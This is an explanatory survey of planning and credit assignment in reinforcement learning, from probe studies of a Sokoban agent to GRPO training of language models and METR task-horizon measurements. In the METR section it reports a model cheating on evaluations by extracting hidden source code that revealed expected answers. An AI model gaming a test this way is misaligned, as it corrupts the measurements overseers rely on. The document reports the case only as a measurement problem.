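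These examples are suggestive, but the experimenters chose them, and many come from levels they designed to make plans easy to see. A broader test used 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plans decoded by the probes became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six steps of waiting raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, and that waiting beyond 16 steps made it slightly worse. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. In the levels that the agent could solve only after waiting, its usual mistake without the wait was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. With more time, it passed up that early reward and solved the whole level.

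### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the third stage was to change the agent's internal plan and see whether its behaviour changed too.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then used the probes' weights to edit the agent's memory. On the squares of the short route, they added the pattern for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction that led along it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

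| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random pattern | Box takes long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The real patterns worked much more often than the random ones in every layer, though the random ones gave very uneven results. After an edit, the probes usually showed a whole new route, which suggests that the network had built a new plan around the change.

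The agent is harder to steer in ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues made single edits at about 24,000 moments in the hardest levels, and the box went the way they wanted 49% of the time. Many edits failed because they required a push that would have left the box stuck, which the agent avoided. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. If they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it.

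Editing the plan for the agent's own steps nearly always worked in the first experiment, which used specially built levels, but only 7% of the time in the second, which used the hardest levels. One likely reason is that the first experiment edited a whole route, while the second edited one square and left the rest of the memory encoding the original plan. Bush and colleagues also suspect that the network plans the boxes' routes first and then fits its own steps around them. In that case, editing a single step would do little as long as the plan for the boxes still required the original step.

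### Pacing to gain time

The agent cannot stand still during normal play, but it can gain extra time by walking in a loop. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes does this, returning to where it started without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points, so a four-step loop loses 0.4. Finishing the level earns 10 points, so ignoring discounting and the points for individual boxes, the loop increases the expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

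Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, before the agent has made many pushes it cannot undo. They also tend to begin when the plan is poor. The F1 score for box pushes averaged 51 at the start of a loop, compared with 68 at the same point in other episodes. During a loop the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

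The experiments are more convincing. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the experimenters replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their pacing with standing still, and the total time they spent on the two stayed about the same.

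Model-free learning can explain how the pacing arose. Early in training, an agent that happened to pace before its first push would have finished more levels, so the actor-critic update would have made pacing more likely. The agent seems to have learned a habit of giving itself time to plan. It didn't need a separate system to calculate when planning was worth the effort, though some theories propose such a system to explain the same choice in people.

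### Does the agent search?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which they define as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and picking the one with the highest value. They looked for a number in the network that represented each plan's value and did not find one. They also found no link between how long the agent needed to think about a level and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in it. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. It may instead keep one plan and repair the parts that look faulty.

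Bush and colleagues saw much the same behaviour but interpret it differently, as search. The two groups disagree about whether the network compares two plans when it rejects a blocked corridor or just corrects one. Failing to find a value for each plan is not strong evidence that the values don't exist, because the network might store them in a form that a simple probe cannot read. The evidence that a plan guides the agent's behaviour is much stronger, since both groups changed what the agent did by editing the plan.

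The plans also have a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on larger boards, and it solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. But on simple zigzag corridors, the network solved every board up to 15 by 15 and none larger, however much computing time it had. A general search procedure with enough time would have solved the longer corridors too.

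Both groups also found signs of planning in a ResNet, a common type of network that passes information once through many layers and has no memory between steps. The result therefore does not depend entirely on the DRC design. But most of the evidence comes from one game, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What extra computation makes possible

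Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, ask more generally how much an agent can gain from computing for longer before it acts. They treat a policy as a program with a limit on its running time and prove two results. First, for some tasks, the best policy runs within a larger limit, while every policy restricted to a sufficiently smaller limit does arbitrarily worse. Second, in some cases a policy with the smaller limit does as well as possible on every training task but fails badly on infinitely many longer tasks.

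By analogy, someone who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can answer every question in it, but to multiply 347 by 82 they need a method and the time to carry it out. If they only practise on the table, their answers won't show whether they have the method.

The proofs show that such tasks exist, but not that they are common, so the experiments matter too. Ghugare and colleagues used a network that applies the same small block repeatedly, so it can compute for longer without more weights. They compared it with a small network that computes once and with a ResNet with about five times as many weights that used about twice as much computation. The table shows success rates at the end of training on four puzzles. In the box puzzles, the agent carries boxes to targets. In the light puzzles, the agent has to produce a given pattern, but each switch also flips its neighbours.

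| Puzzle | Repeated block, 10 rounds | ResNet | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, moved to a neighbouring quarter of the board | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Four boxes, two already on targets | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights, 3 by 3 | 100% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights, 4 by 5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The repeated block also beat the ResNet on most tests of longer, unfamiliar tasks. The ResNet had a larger computing budget, so the advantage cannot come from the amount of computation alone. A repeated block seems to suit puzzles whose solutions use the same operation many times. In mazes, where the agent mostly had to join familiar stretches of path, extra rounds helped only a little.

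The experimenters tested whether extra computation helps only because a better player gathers better experience. They trained an agent with five rounds of computation on the experience of an agent with one round, which played poorly. The five-round agent still learned to play well. The one-round agent's experience was therefore enough to learn good play from, but its own network could not do so.

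Ghugare and colleagues also measured how much an agent loses by switching to one round of computation for a few moves. In a box puzzle, the loss was greatest in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero near the end. The Sokoban agent does most of its pacing at the start of a level, when extra computation is likely to help most. They did not look for plans inside their networks, so their results show that longer computation helps but not what the networks compute.

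### Extracting a world model from a policy

The Sokoban agent needs some knowledge of what pushing does in order to plan a push, although it was never trained to predict this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have some knowledge of what its actions do, however it learned.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal and its view of the situation. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the wrench, then reach the broken machine", and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or fetch an engineer". The failure rate, δ (delta), measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.9 has to achieve it at least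 8% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this minimum for every goal up to depth n.

The proof shows how to extract the model by offering the agent choices and watching which it takes. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We give the agent this goal: "Go left and then press the button 500 times, with the door opening at most k times; or go right and press it 500 times, with the door opening more than k times." A perfect agent goes whichever way is more likely to succeed. If the door opens half the time, it goes right when k is 200 and left when k is 300, and it switches at about 250. We can then divide 250 by 500 to get the probability, 0.5, without pressing the button ourselves.

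We can still estimate the probability from a poor agent's choices, but less precisely. With δ = 0.9, the agent may pick the less likely option as long as it is at least a tenth as likely as the other. When k is 265 or more, the door is so unlikely to open more than k times that going right would break this rule. Going left would break it when k is 234 or less. The agent must switch somewhere in between, so our estimate will lie between about 0.47 and 0.53.

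The theorem gives a more cautious limit that covers every transition. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the extracted estimate is wrong by at most:

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5, n = 501 and δ = 0.9, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 500 × 0.1 = 50. The fraction is therefore 0.01 and its square root is 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The next table gives the results for other depths and for an optimal agent.

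| Goal depth | Largest error, δ = 0.9 | Largest error, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 501 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5,001 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 501 must therefore contain about as good a model as one that does perfectly on goals of depth 51. Performance on long goals is strong evidence about an agent's model because even a small misjudgement of the odds adds up over many steps.

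The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, with the same depth of 501 and failure rate of 0.9, the error can be as large as about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions. This makes sense because an agent can do reasonably well without knowing about rare events.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not contain a world model. Suppose its goal is to have the door open immediately, and it can press a red button or a blue one. It presses red if red works 90% of the time and blue 20%, but also if the figures are 3% and 2%. Its choice shows which button is better, but not how often either works. Even if the agent chose perfectly for every such goal, any single probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

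A longer goal changes this because it can require a certain number of successes. The agent then has to compare the button's success rate with a figure we choose, and we can find the rate by changing that figure.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent sees everything relevant, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Sokoban violates the last condition because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The Sokoban agent also pursues the same goal in every level, so researchers can't offer it the choices the proof relies on. The theorem is consistent with what researchers found inside that agent but does not imply it.

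Few real agents would meet the guarantee on every goal. To see how much this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random world of 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem implied nothing about them. The models extracted from them were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem may therefore hold approximately under looser conditions, at least in worlds this simple.

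More importantly, an agent can contain a model without using it. For example, it could choose every move by looking it up in an enormous table that lists the best first move for each situation and goal. We could extract a world model from the table by the method above, but the agent would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say their proof concerns what the policy encodes, not whether the agent plans with it. To find out how an agent reaches its choices, researchers still have to look inside it, as they did with the Sokoban player.

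Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true in that a general agent will end up with a model, but it does not rule out using model-free training to produce one. They argue that if learning a model is unavoidable, designers may as well build one in explicitly. The Sokoban results weaken that argument a little, because a model-free agent learned the game faster than most agents with explicit models.

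### How an agent learns and how it decides

The terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe how an agent learns, but people often use them for how it decides as well. The two can come apart:

| Agent | Explicit world model in training? | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD agent in the corridor | No | Looks up stored values |
| DRC agent in Sokoban | No | Forms and revises a plan inside its network |
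| Dreamer | Yes | Follows its policy without looking ahead |
| MuZero | Yes | Searches with its model |
| Thinker | Yes | Tries out imagined moves that it has learned to choose |

When an agent's training is model-free, its designers have not built a separate part that predicts the next state, which they could inspect or reuse. Chung and colleagues can display Thinker's imagined moves as pictures, whereas Bush and colleagues had to guess what the DRC agent might represent and train probes to find it. Designers could also reuse a separate model of how pushing moves boxes for a new goal, such as keeping one box off its target. The DRC agent's knowledge of pushing is tied to a single goal, and none of these experiments tested whether the agent could use it for another.

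The trained network's computations determine how far ahead an agent looks, whether it can drop a bad plan before acting on it, and whether it benefits from more time. The training method does not settle these questions, so an agent that has learned only from reward may still act on a plan 50 steps long.

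## Language models trained by reinforcement

The Sokoban agent began with a random network and learned only from reward. Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through a much longer stage called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Reinforcement learning then changes which tokens it picks, based on how well its finished answers score.

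In this setting the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy. *VAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, treats the transitions as deterministic because writing a token always adds that token to the text, so the model has nothing to learn about how its actions change the text. A value function would estimate whether a half-written answer will turn out to be correct, which is much harder to tell.

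### Training on checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained one. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. It wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning in a marked section before the final answer.
3. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format.
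4. An update made the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely.

Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at this stage, and the program did not grade the reasoning. Even so, the answers grew longer, and the model began to check its steps and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it went back over its work.

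DeepSeek did not use a learned judge for questions whose answers a program can check, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Many questions have no such answer, so DeepSeek also trained the final R1 model on examples of reasoning and with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

### Reinforcement without a value function

R1-Zero learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is:

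Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers that receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The first answer's advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the second's is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

| Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
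| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly than a common one. When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question because there is no difference in reward to compare. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) avoids this waste by storing the useful samples until there are enough for an update.

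Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the first and fourth answers and lowers it in the other two. The update also limits how far any token's probability can move at once, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

GRPO learns no value function. The group's mean reward serves as a rough value for the question, but the method discards it after the update and never estimates the value of a half-written answer. This is the policy-only learning that the corridor agent could use, with a better baseline. DeepSeek dropped the critic for practical reasons. A critic is typically about as large as the language model, so it needs a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

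GRPO often runs without discounting (γ = 1), according to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025). R1's answers to AIME questions average about 23,000 tokens, and the reward at the end counts in full for the first token. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, it would count for almost nothing. GRPO can therefore reinforce an early choice that helps much later without a critic to pass the value back. But it gives the same credit to the thousands of other choices in the same answer. If the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the mistake gets the same +1 as the correction. Mistakes become less likely only over many answers, because they appear more often in the ones that fail.

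### The case for keeping a critic

The main alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is an actor-critic method. Its critic estimates a value at each token, so it can in principle lower the score of a wrong step in an answer that ends correctly. Early versions did badly on long reasoning, and ByteDance's model scored only 5 out of 100 on AIME 2024 with ordinary PPO.

*VAPO* traces part of the failure to λ, the setting that ran from one-step TD to full credit in the two-step task. At the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Beyond that, the critic learns almost entirely from its own later estimates, which are wrong at first. ByteDance's researchers trained the critic in advance on complete answers from a fixed policy, and then kept its λ at 1. For the actor they made λ depend on the length of the answer, l:

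λ = 1 − 1 / (αl)

If α is 0.05, for example, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. With these and several other changes, the model scored 60.4, over ten points more than the best earlier method without a critic achieved from the same pretrained model. The other changes included extra training to imitate correct answers, so the critic may not account for the whole lead. Still, the result shows that a critic can work on long answers, and that using a poor critic gives worse results than using none.

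### Credit across a long task

A single answer, however long, is simpler than the work of a language-model agent, which proceeds in turns. The agent writes a command, a program or website responds, and the agent writes the next command. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on how to divide the credit and gives typical sizes:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problem | 1 | 200–800 |
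| Competition mathematics problem | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated housework or shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

If a software agent makes one bad call at turn 3 and fails, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later turns equally.

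Researchers can estimate the value of a half-finished mathematics answer by having the model complete it several times and counting the successes. If six of eight completions succeed from one point and two of eight from the next, the step in between probably made success less likely. This method is harder to use with an agent that has changed a database or sent a message, because it often cannot return to the same point to try again.

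Old records may not help either. Suppose an agent resends a request whenever the server is busy, and only then, and always succeeds, but the record does not show when the server was busy. The record would be the same whether resending rescued the busy cases and would have been harmless in the others, or the busy cases would have succeeded anyway and resending would have ruined the others. Zhang proves that in such a case no method can determine from the text, actions and rewards alone even whether an action helps or harms on average.

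Several methods try to assign credit to individual steps without training a critic. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent's own language model reassess each step once the outcome is known. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for the step, weighting the two by how improbable the response was under the model.

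*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also starts by comparing actions, but shrinks the resulting advantage when later luck explains most of the difference in returns. If the choice of action accounts for a fifth of the variation in returns from some state, a step-level advantage of +1 counts as +0.2. Actor-critic methods for agents also remain in use, and *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) lists ArCHer as an example.

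Both *AdaStep* and the granularity-adaptive method outperformed competing methods in ALFWorld and WebShop. Those tasks take 5 to 20 turns, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that take hundreds.

### When reward teaches an agent to think

R1-Zero learned to write long passages that brought no reward by themselves. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when ordinary model-free learning should produce such behaviour. They define thinking as actions that bring no direct reward and do not change the outside world, but lead the agent to act in ways that bring more reward later.

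Hanna and Corrado's formal setting, a thought Markov decision process, gives the agent a thought state, τ, alongside the environment state, s. At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action, which changes s and may bring a reward, or a thought action, which changes only τ and brings none. The policy depends on both s and τ, so the agent may act differently in the same environment state after a thought. Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought has a fixed result, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can always reach some reward. If rewards could be negative, an agent might think forever to put off a penalty.

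Suppose the agent in the corridor always heads for the side door, worth 5, when it is in thought state 1, and walks to the reward of 10 at the end when it is in thought state 2. It is at A in thought state 1, and γ is 0.9. Walking to the end from A is worth 7.29, and switching to thought state 2 takes one step, so thinking first is worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. If the agent walks on without thinking, it turns back at B and takes the door, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05.

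| Choice in A, thought state 1 | At first | After it has learned to keep walking in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the side door | 5 | 5 |
| Walk on | 4.05 | 7.29 |
| Think, then act | 6.56 | 6.56 |

At first, learning favours thinking, but once the agent can walk straight on, thinking only wastes a step. Hanna and Corrado prove both results in general. If an update makes the agent think where it previously acted, the policy in the new thought state must already be worth more than the policy in the old one. The best possible policy never thinks, because it could take the same action sooner.

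A thought can also help an agent find a reward in the first place. Suppose the agent reaches the goal 2% of the time without thinking and 40% of the time after the right thought, which it has one time in ten. Thinking then doubles its chance of success to 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, even if no other thought leads to the goal.

In all these cases the useful behaviour has to be in the policy before reward can train the agent to use it. Hanna and Corrado suggest that language models acquire it in pretraining. They gave 11 models sums of five four-digit numbers to test whether intermediate text raises the value of a situation. No model got more than 7.2% right without such text, but with the partial sums in the prompt, the models got between 28.5% and 96.1% right. The test shows that the models could benefit from such steps, which is the condition the theorem requires. It does not show that they would have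 written the steps themselves, because the experimenters supplied the partial sums and left only one addition of two numbers.

A second experiment did involve learning. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid could move or output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. During pretraining it copied a player that output A before going to one corner and B before going to the opposite corner. It was then rewarded only after visiting both corners in order. The pretrained agent learned this task much faster when it could use the letters, and a trained agent output A, went to the first corner, output B and went to the second. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without letters.

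The pretrained agent that could not use letters also learned, but slowly. A few moves in one direction were enough to trigger its habit of going to the corner in that direction. So the letters made existing skills easier to call up but did not create them.

The theorem about the best policy also needs care when applied to language models, because it assumes the agent can hold the right action for every situation. A network that does a limited amount of computation per token cannot hold the answer to every sum. Writing intermediate results gives it more computation, much as pacing did for the Sokoban player. Without discounting, thinking also does not reduce the return until the answer reaches its length limit.

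### Planning within the network

A language model can also plan without writing out its reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, patterns in its network for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit".

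The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. As with the edits to the Sokoban player's memory, the change in behaviour shows that the network was using the information. The plan reached only one line ahead, and the experiment did not test whether pretraining or later reward had produced it.

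### What a task horizon measures

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% task horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the evaluators time people on each task, run the model on it about eight times, and fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If the odds of success halved each time task length doubled, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 80 minutes.

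In January, METR (2026) published a table listing a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the first set of tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours in length. All of them involved software or research.

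Cheating makes newer horizon values even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that required judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

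Agents do less well on real work than the benchmark suggests. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can do. The gap is real, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the models improve. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

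These figures are based on how long people take to do a task, which shows how demanding the task is for people but not how far ahead an agent plans. An agent can finish a long task by taking one short step at a time and reacting to what happens. Dreamer reached diamonds in Minecraft while imagining only 15 steps ahead. But a single chess move that takes a person two minutes may need a deep search.

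An agent's horizon can also grow without any change in lookahead. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and a single uncorrected mistake causes it to fail the task. If it corrects none of its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it learns to correct half of them, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons largely to this kind of improvement, in reliability and in adapting to mistakes.

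### Imitation or planning

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Steven Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people. He says pretraining teaches a model what a skilled person would write next, and reinforcement learning adds comparatively little. Human brains, he thinks, instead get their power from reinforcement learning and planning with a model. A language model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is not a human-like agent in the sense used here, because it learns no value function to score its thoughts.

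Byrnes cites several papers that play down the role of reinforcement. One, by Yue and colleagues in 2025, found that given enough attempts, pretrained models could solve as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning, or more. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 2% to 80% makes it far more useful, but may only increase how often it produces solutions it could already produce. A reader of Byrnes's essay objects that reinforcement learning is a growing share of the training companies do, so findings from 2025 may not hold for long.

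The other reading is based on what the models do when they reason. A chain of thought can propose an approach, work out where it leads, judge the result and try something else. A model-based planner with an actor and a critic follows the same loop, although here one network does every part and nobody trained the parts separately. R1-Zero did more of this as training went on, even though it was rewarded only for its answer and format. Models have also improved most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. That pattern would be harder to explain if the models' abilities came almost entirely from imitation, although companies may also collect more human examples in those fields.

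These readings conflict less than they seem to. Byrnes's claim is mainly about where a model's abilities came from, while the other is about how the model reaches an answer. A model could learn to plan by imitating people who plan. Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment fits both readings, since pretraining supplied the skills and reward taught the agent when to use them. Byrnes accepts that language models capture deep knowledge. The real disagreement is over whether reinforcement can take these models well beyond what people have written.

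Researchers could test this directly by giving a reinforced model and its pretrained version repeated attempts at new problems. If the reinforced model regularly solved problems that the pretrained version could not solve even with many times the computing time, reinforcement would have added more than consistency. Researchers could also remove examples of planning and self-correction from the pretraining text and see whether reward still produced these behaviors. If it did not, that would support Byrnes's view.

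Experimenters could test whether a chain of thought guides a model's choice by altering one written prediction, for example so that a promising approach appears to fail, and seeing whether the model switches to another. If it didn't switch, the model would not be planning through its written reasoning. Switching would be evidence that it was, but would not show where this way of planning came from.

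Byrnes proposes a harder test in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world, with no new human text, to see whether they build up new sciences as people did. He thinks today's models would fail, because they have no reliable way to choose which new ideas to keep, and their mistakes would accumulate. In a smaller version, a model would work in an unfamiliar field for months, and researchers would check whether its later discoveries built on its earlier ones.

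The evidence from real research is mixed so far. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas.

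## How a learned value function motivates a plan to get candy

Byrnes has worked out in some detail how reinforcement learning and model-based planning might fit together in the human brain. In one of his examples, a tired person thinks of picking the lock on a cabinet and eating the candy inside. They may get up and do it or stay where they are. Byrnes's account explains why they do one or the other without assuming that the person calculates what the plan is worth.

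He offers the account as his own view and does not claim that neuroscientists agree with it. Experiments by other researchers support some parts of it well but barely address others.

### From a thought to an action

In this account, a thought is whatever a person has in mind at a given moment, including what they see, remember or intend. A plan is one kind of thought. The brain deals with it in five steps:

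1. The thought generator settles on a thought, such as "I'm going to pick the lock and eat the candy".
2. The value function produces a guess at the thought's valence. Hundreds of smaller learned predictors estimate what is about to happen in the body, such as a sweet taste or a racing heart.
3. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem set the actual valence. They often just copy the guess, but they can override it, for example if the person has stubbed a toe.
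4. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, and it can move the muscles and bring up further thoughts. If the valence is negative, the thought goes and the thought generator produces another.
5. The actual valence trains the value function to guess better next time, and trains the thought generator to produce thoughts with higher valence.

This is an actor-critic design with a world model. The thought generator, roughly the cortex, is both the actor and the world model, and the value function, in the striatum, is the critic. MuZero has no equivalent of the third step; it scores a plan using only predicted rewards and a learned value.

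Byrnes argues that people compare most plans one after another. Someone might think of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keep whichever thought has the higher valence. He doubts the brain can hold both thoughts at once, because each is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and the two patterns would need many of the same neurons.

### Scoring the candy plan

Byrnes describes the value function as roughly a weighted sum over the concepts active in a thought:

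valence guess = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is how strongly the first concept is active, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight the person has learned for it. The numbers in the next table are illustrative. Eating candy has a weight of +10 and getting up when tired has a weight of −3. Getting up is fully active in both cases because the person would have to do it straight away.

| What the person expects | Activation of "eating candy" | From the candy | From getting up | Total |
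|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success soon, and likely | 0.9 | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Success remote or doubtful | 0.2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

The person gets up in the first case, but in the second the thought disappears and they think of something else. The plan's positive and negative value are equal when the activation is 0.3.

The weight on candy is the same in both rows. Only the activation differs, and it comes from the thought generator, which has learned how locks behave and how long they take to open. The activation is strong if the person expects to be eating candy in a minute, and weak if they have never picked a lock or expect it to take six hours. The value function's output therefore depends on probability and delay, although the function estimates neither.

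A person estimating utility explicitly could also get 6, by judging that the plan has a 90% chance of success, multiplying 0.9 by 10 and subtracting 3. The two methods agree here because the activation happens to equal the probability, but Byrnes's account doesn't guarantee that. For example, a plan with a 90% chance of success in six hours might have an activation of only 0.2.

The score also depends on how the person thinks about an outcome. In an example from Byrnes, someone might prefer a set of five lovely plates and ten ugly ones to the five lovely plates alone, because it has more plates. They might also prefer five ordinary plates to the mixed set, because the average quality is higher, and prefer five lovely plates to five ordinary ones. These preferences are circular, which would be impossible if each set had one fixed value. Byrnes bases the example on similar findings about how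 people judge sets of goods, but nobody seems to have run this exact experiment.

Byrnes argues that a thought generator trained to produce high-valence thoughts would not learn to predict candy all the time, because a separate process trains its predictions. That process compares them with what the person then sees and hears, whether or not the result is pleasant. Someone at a desk can imagine scuba diving but cannot make themselves believe they are doing it. But people sometimes talk themselves into expecting what they want, so the separation between predicting and wanting is probably imperfect.

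### How the weights form

The weights come from something like TD learning. When the actual valence differs from the guess, each weight changes in proportion to the error and to how active its concept was:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × xᵢ

Whatever the person was thinking about gets the credit, whether it deserves it or not. Suppose someone first eats candy while thinking about their lucky socks. Both weights start at 0, both concepts are fully active, the candy brings a reward of 10 and the learning rate is 0.5. Ignoring any later rewards, the weights change as follows:

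| What happens | Guess | Reward | Weight on candy | Weight on socks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy with lucky socks | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
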